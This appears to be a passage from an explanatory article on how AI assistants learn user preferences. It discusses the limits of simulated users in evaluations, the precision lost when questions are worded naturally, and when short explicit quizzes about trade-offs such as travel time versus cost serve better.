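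Instructions can make a simulated user less forthcoming, but only up to a point. M R and colleagues told their simulated user to reveal one detail at a time and to deflect broad questions. It volunteered almost nothing to their main trained model, but 31% of its answers to that model still contained two or more hidden details.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated users were too cooperative and the choice of simulation changed an AI's score. Several earlier results, including those for PrefDisco, BED-LLM's film questions and GUIDE, come only from simulated users. These results are probably better evidence about which method works best than about how many questions a person would have to answer.

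Experiments with simulated users can even be misleading about which methods work better. When Li and colleagues repeated their GATE experiments with simulated users, methods that did well with people generally also did well in simulation for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. Simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of open questions the most, because a language model with a complete profile can answer "What matters to you?" with a full list, while a person may just say "Something cheap."

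### What natural wording loses

An assistant that makes its questions sound natural can lose the exact quantities. "Do you care more about time or money?" is a normal thing to ask, but it doesn't test whether an hour is worth more than €12 to the user. The answer is also harder to interpret, because the assistant has to guess what the user was picturing.

The assistant can avoid much of this by asking about real options. "I found a 3-hour train for €120 and an 8-hour coach for €60. Which would you prefer?" is as precise as the artificial choice and sounds like ordinary help with a booking. The assistant usually learns almost as much this way, since the best pair of trips to recommend is also the best pair to ask about, at least if the user makes no errors. But real options, like past bookings, can't show how much the user values each feature when those features always come together, as speed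 and comfort might.

Leaving room for unexpected replies also helps. If the user answers "Neither, I can't leave before noon", a system that accepts only two answers will either lose this information or push the user into a misleading choice. A language model can treat the reply as a new constraint and look for other trips.

A short, explicit quiz is better when many later decisions depend on the same few trade-offs. Someone setting up an investment account will probably expect questions about risk, and a casual remark like "I don't mind a bit of risk" is too vague to guide years of decisions about their savings. The quiz doesn't have to be difficult, since Bıyık and colleagues found that people can easily answer well-chosen comparisons.

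A quiz also makes clear that the answers will affect later decisions. A user who says "whatever's cheapest" while chatting about a weekend trip may not realise that the assistant will apply that preference to every future booking. If the assistant says, "I'll use your next two answers for all your trips", the user has a reason to think about them and a chance to object.
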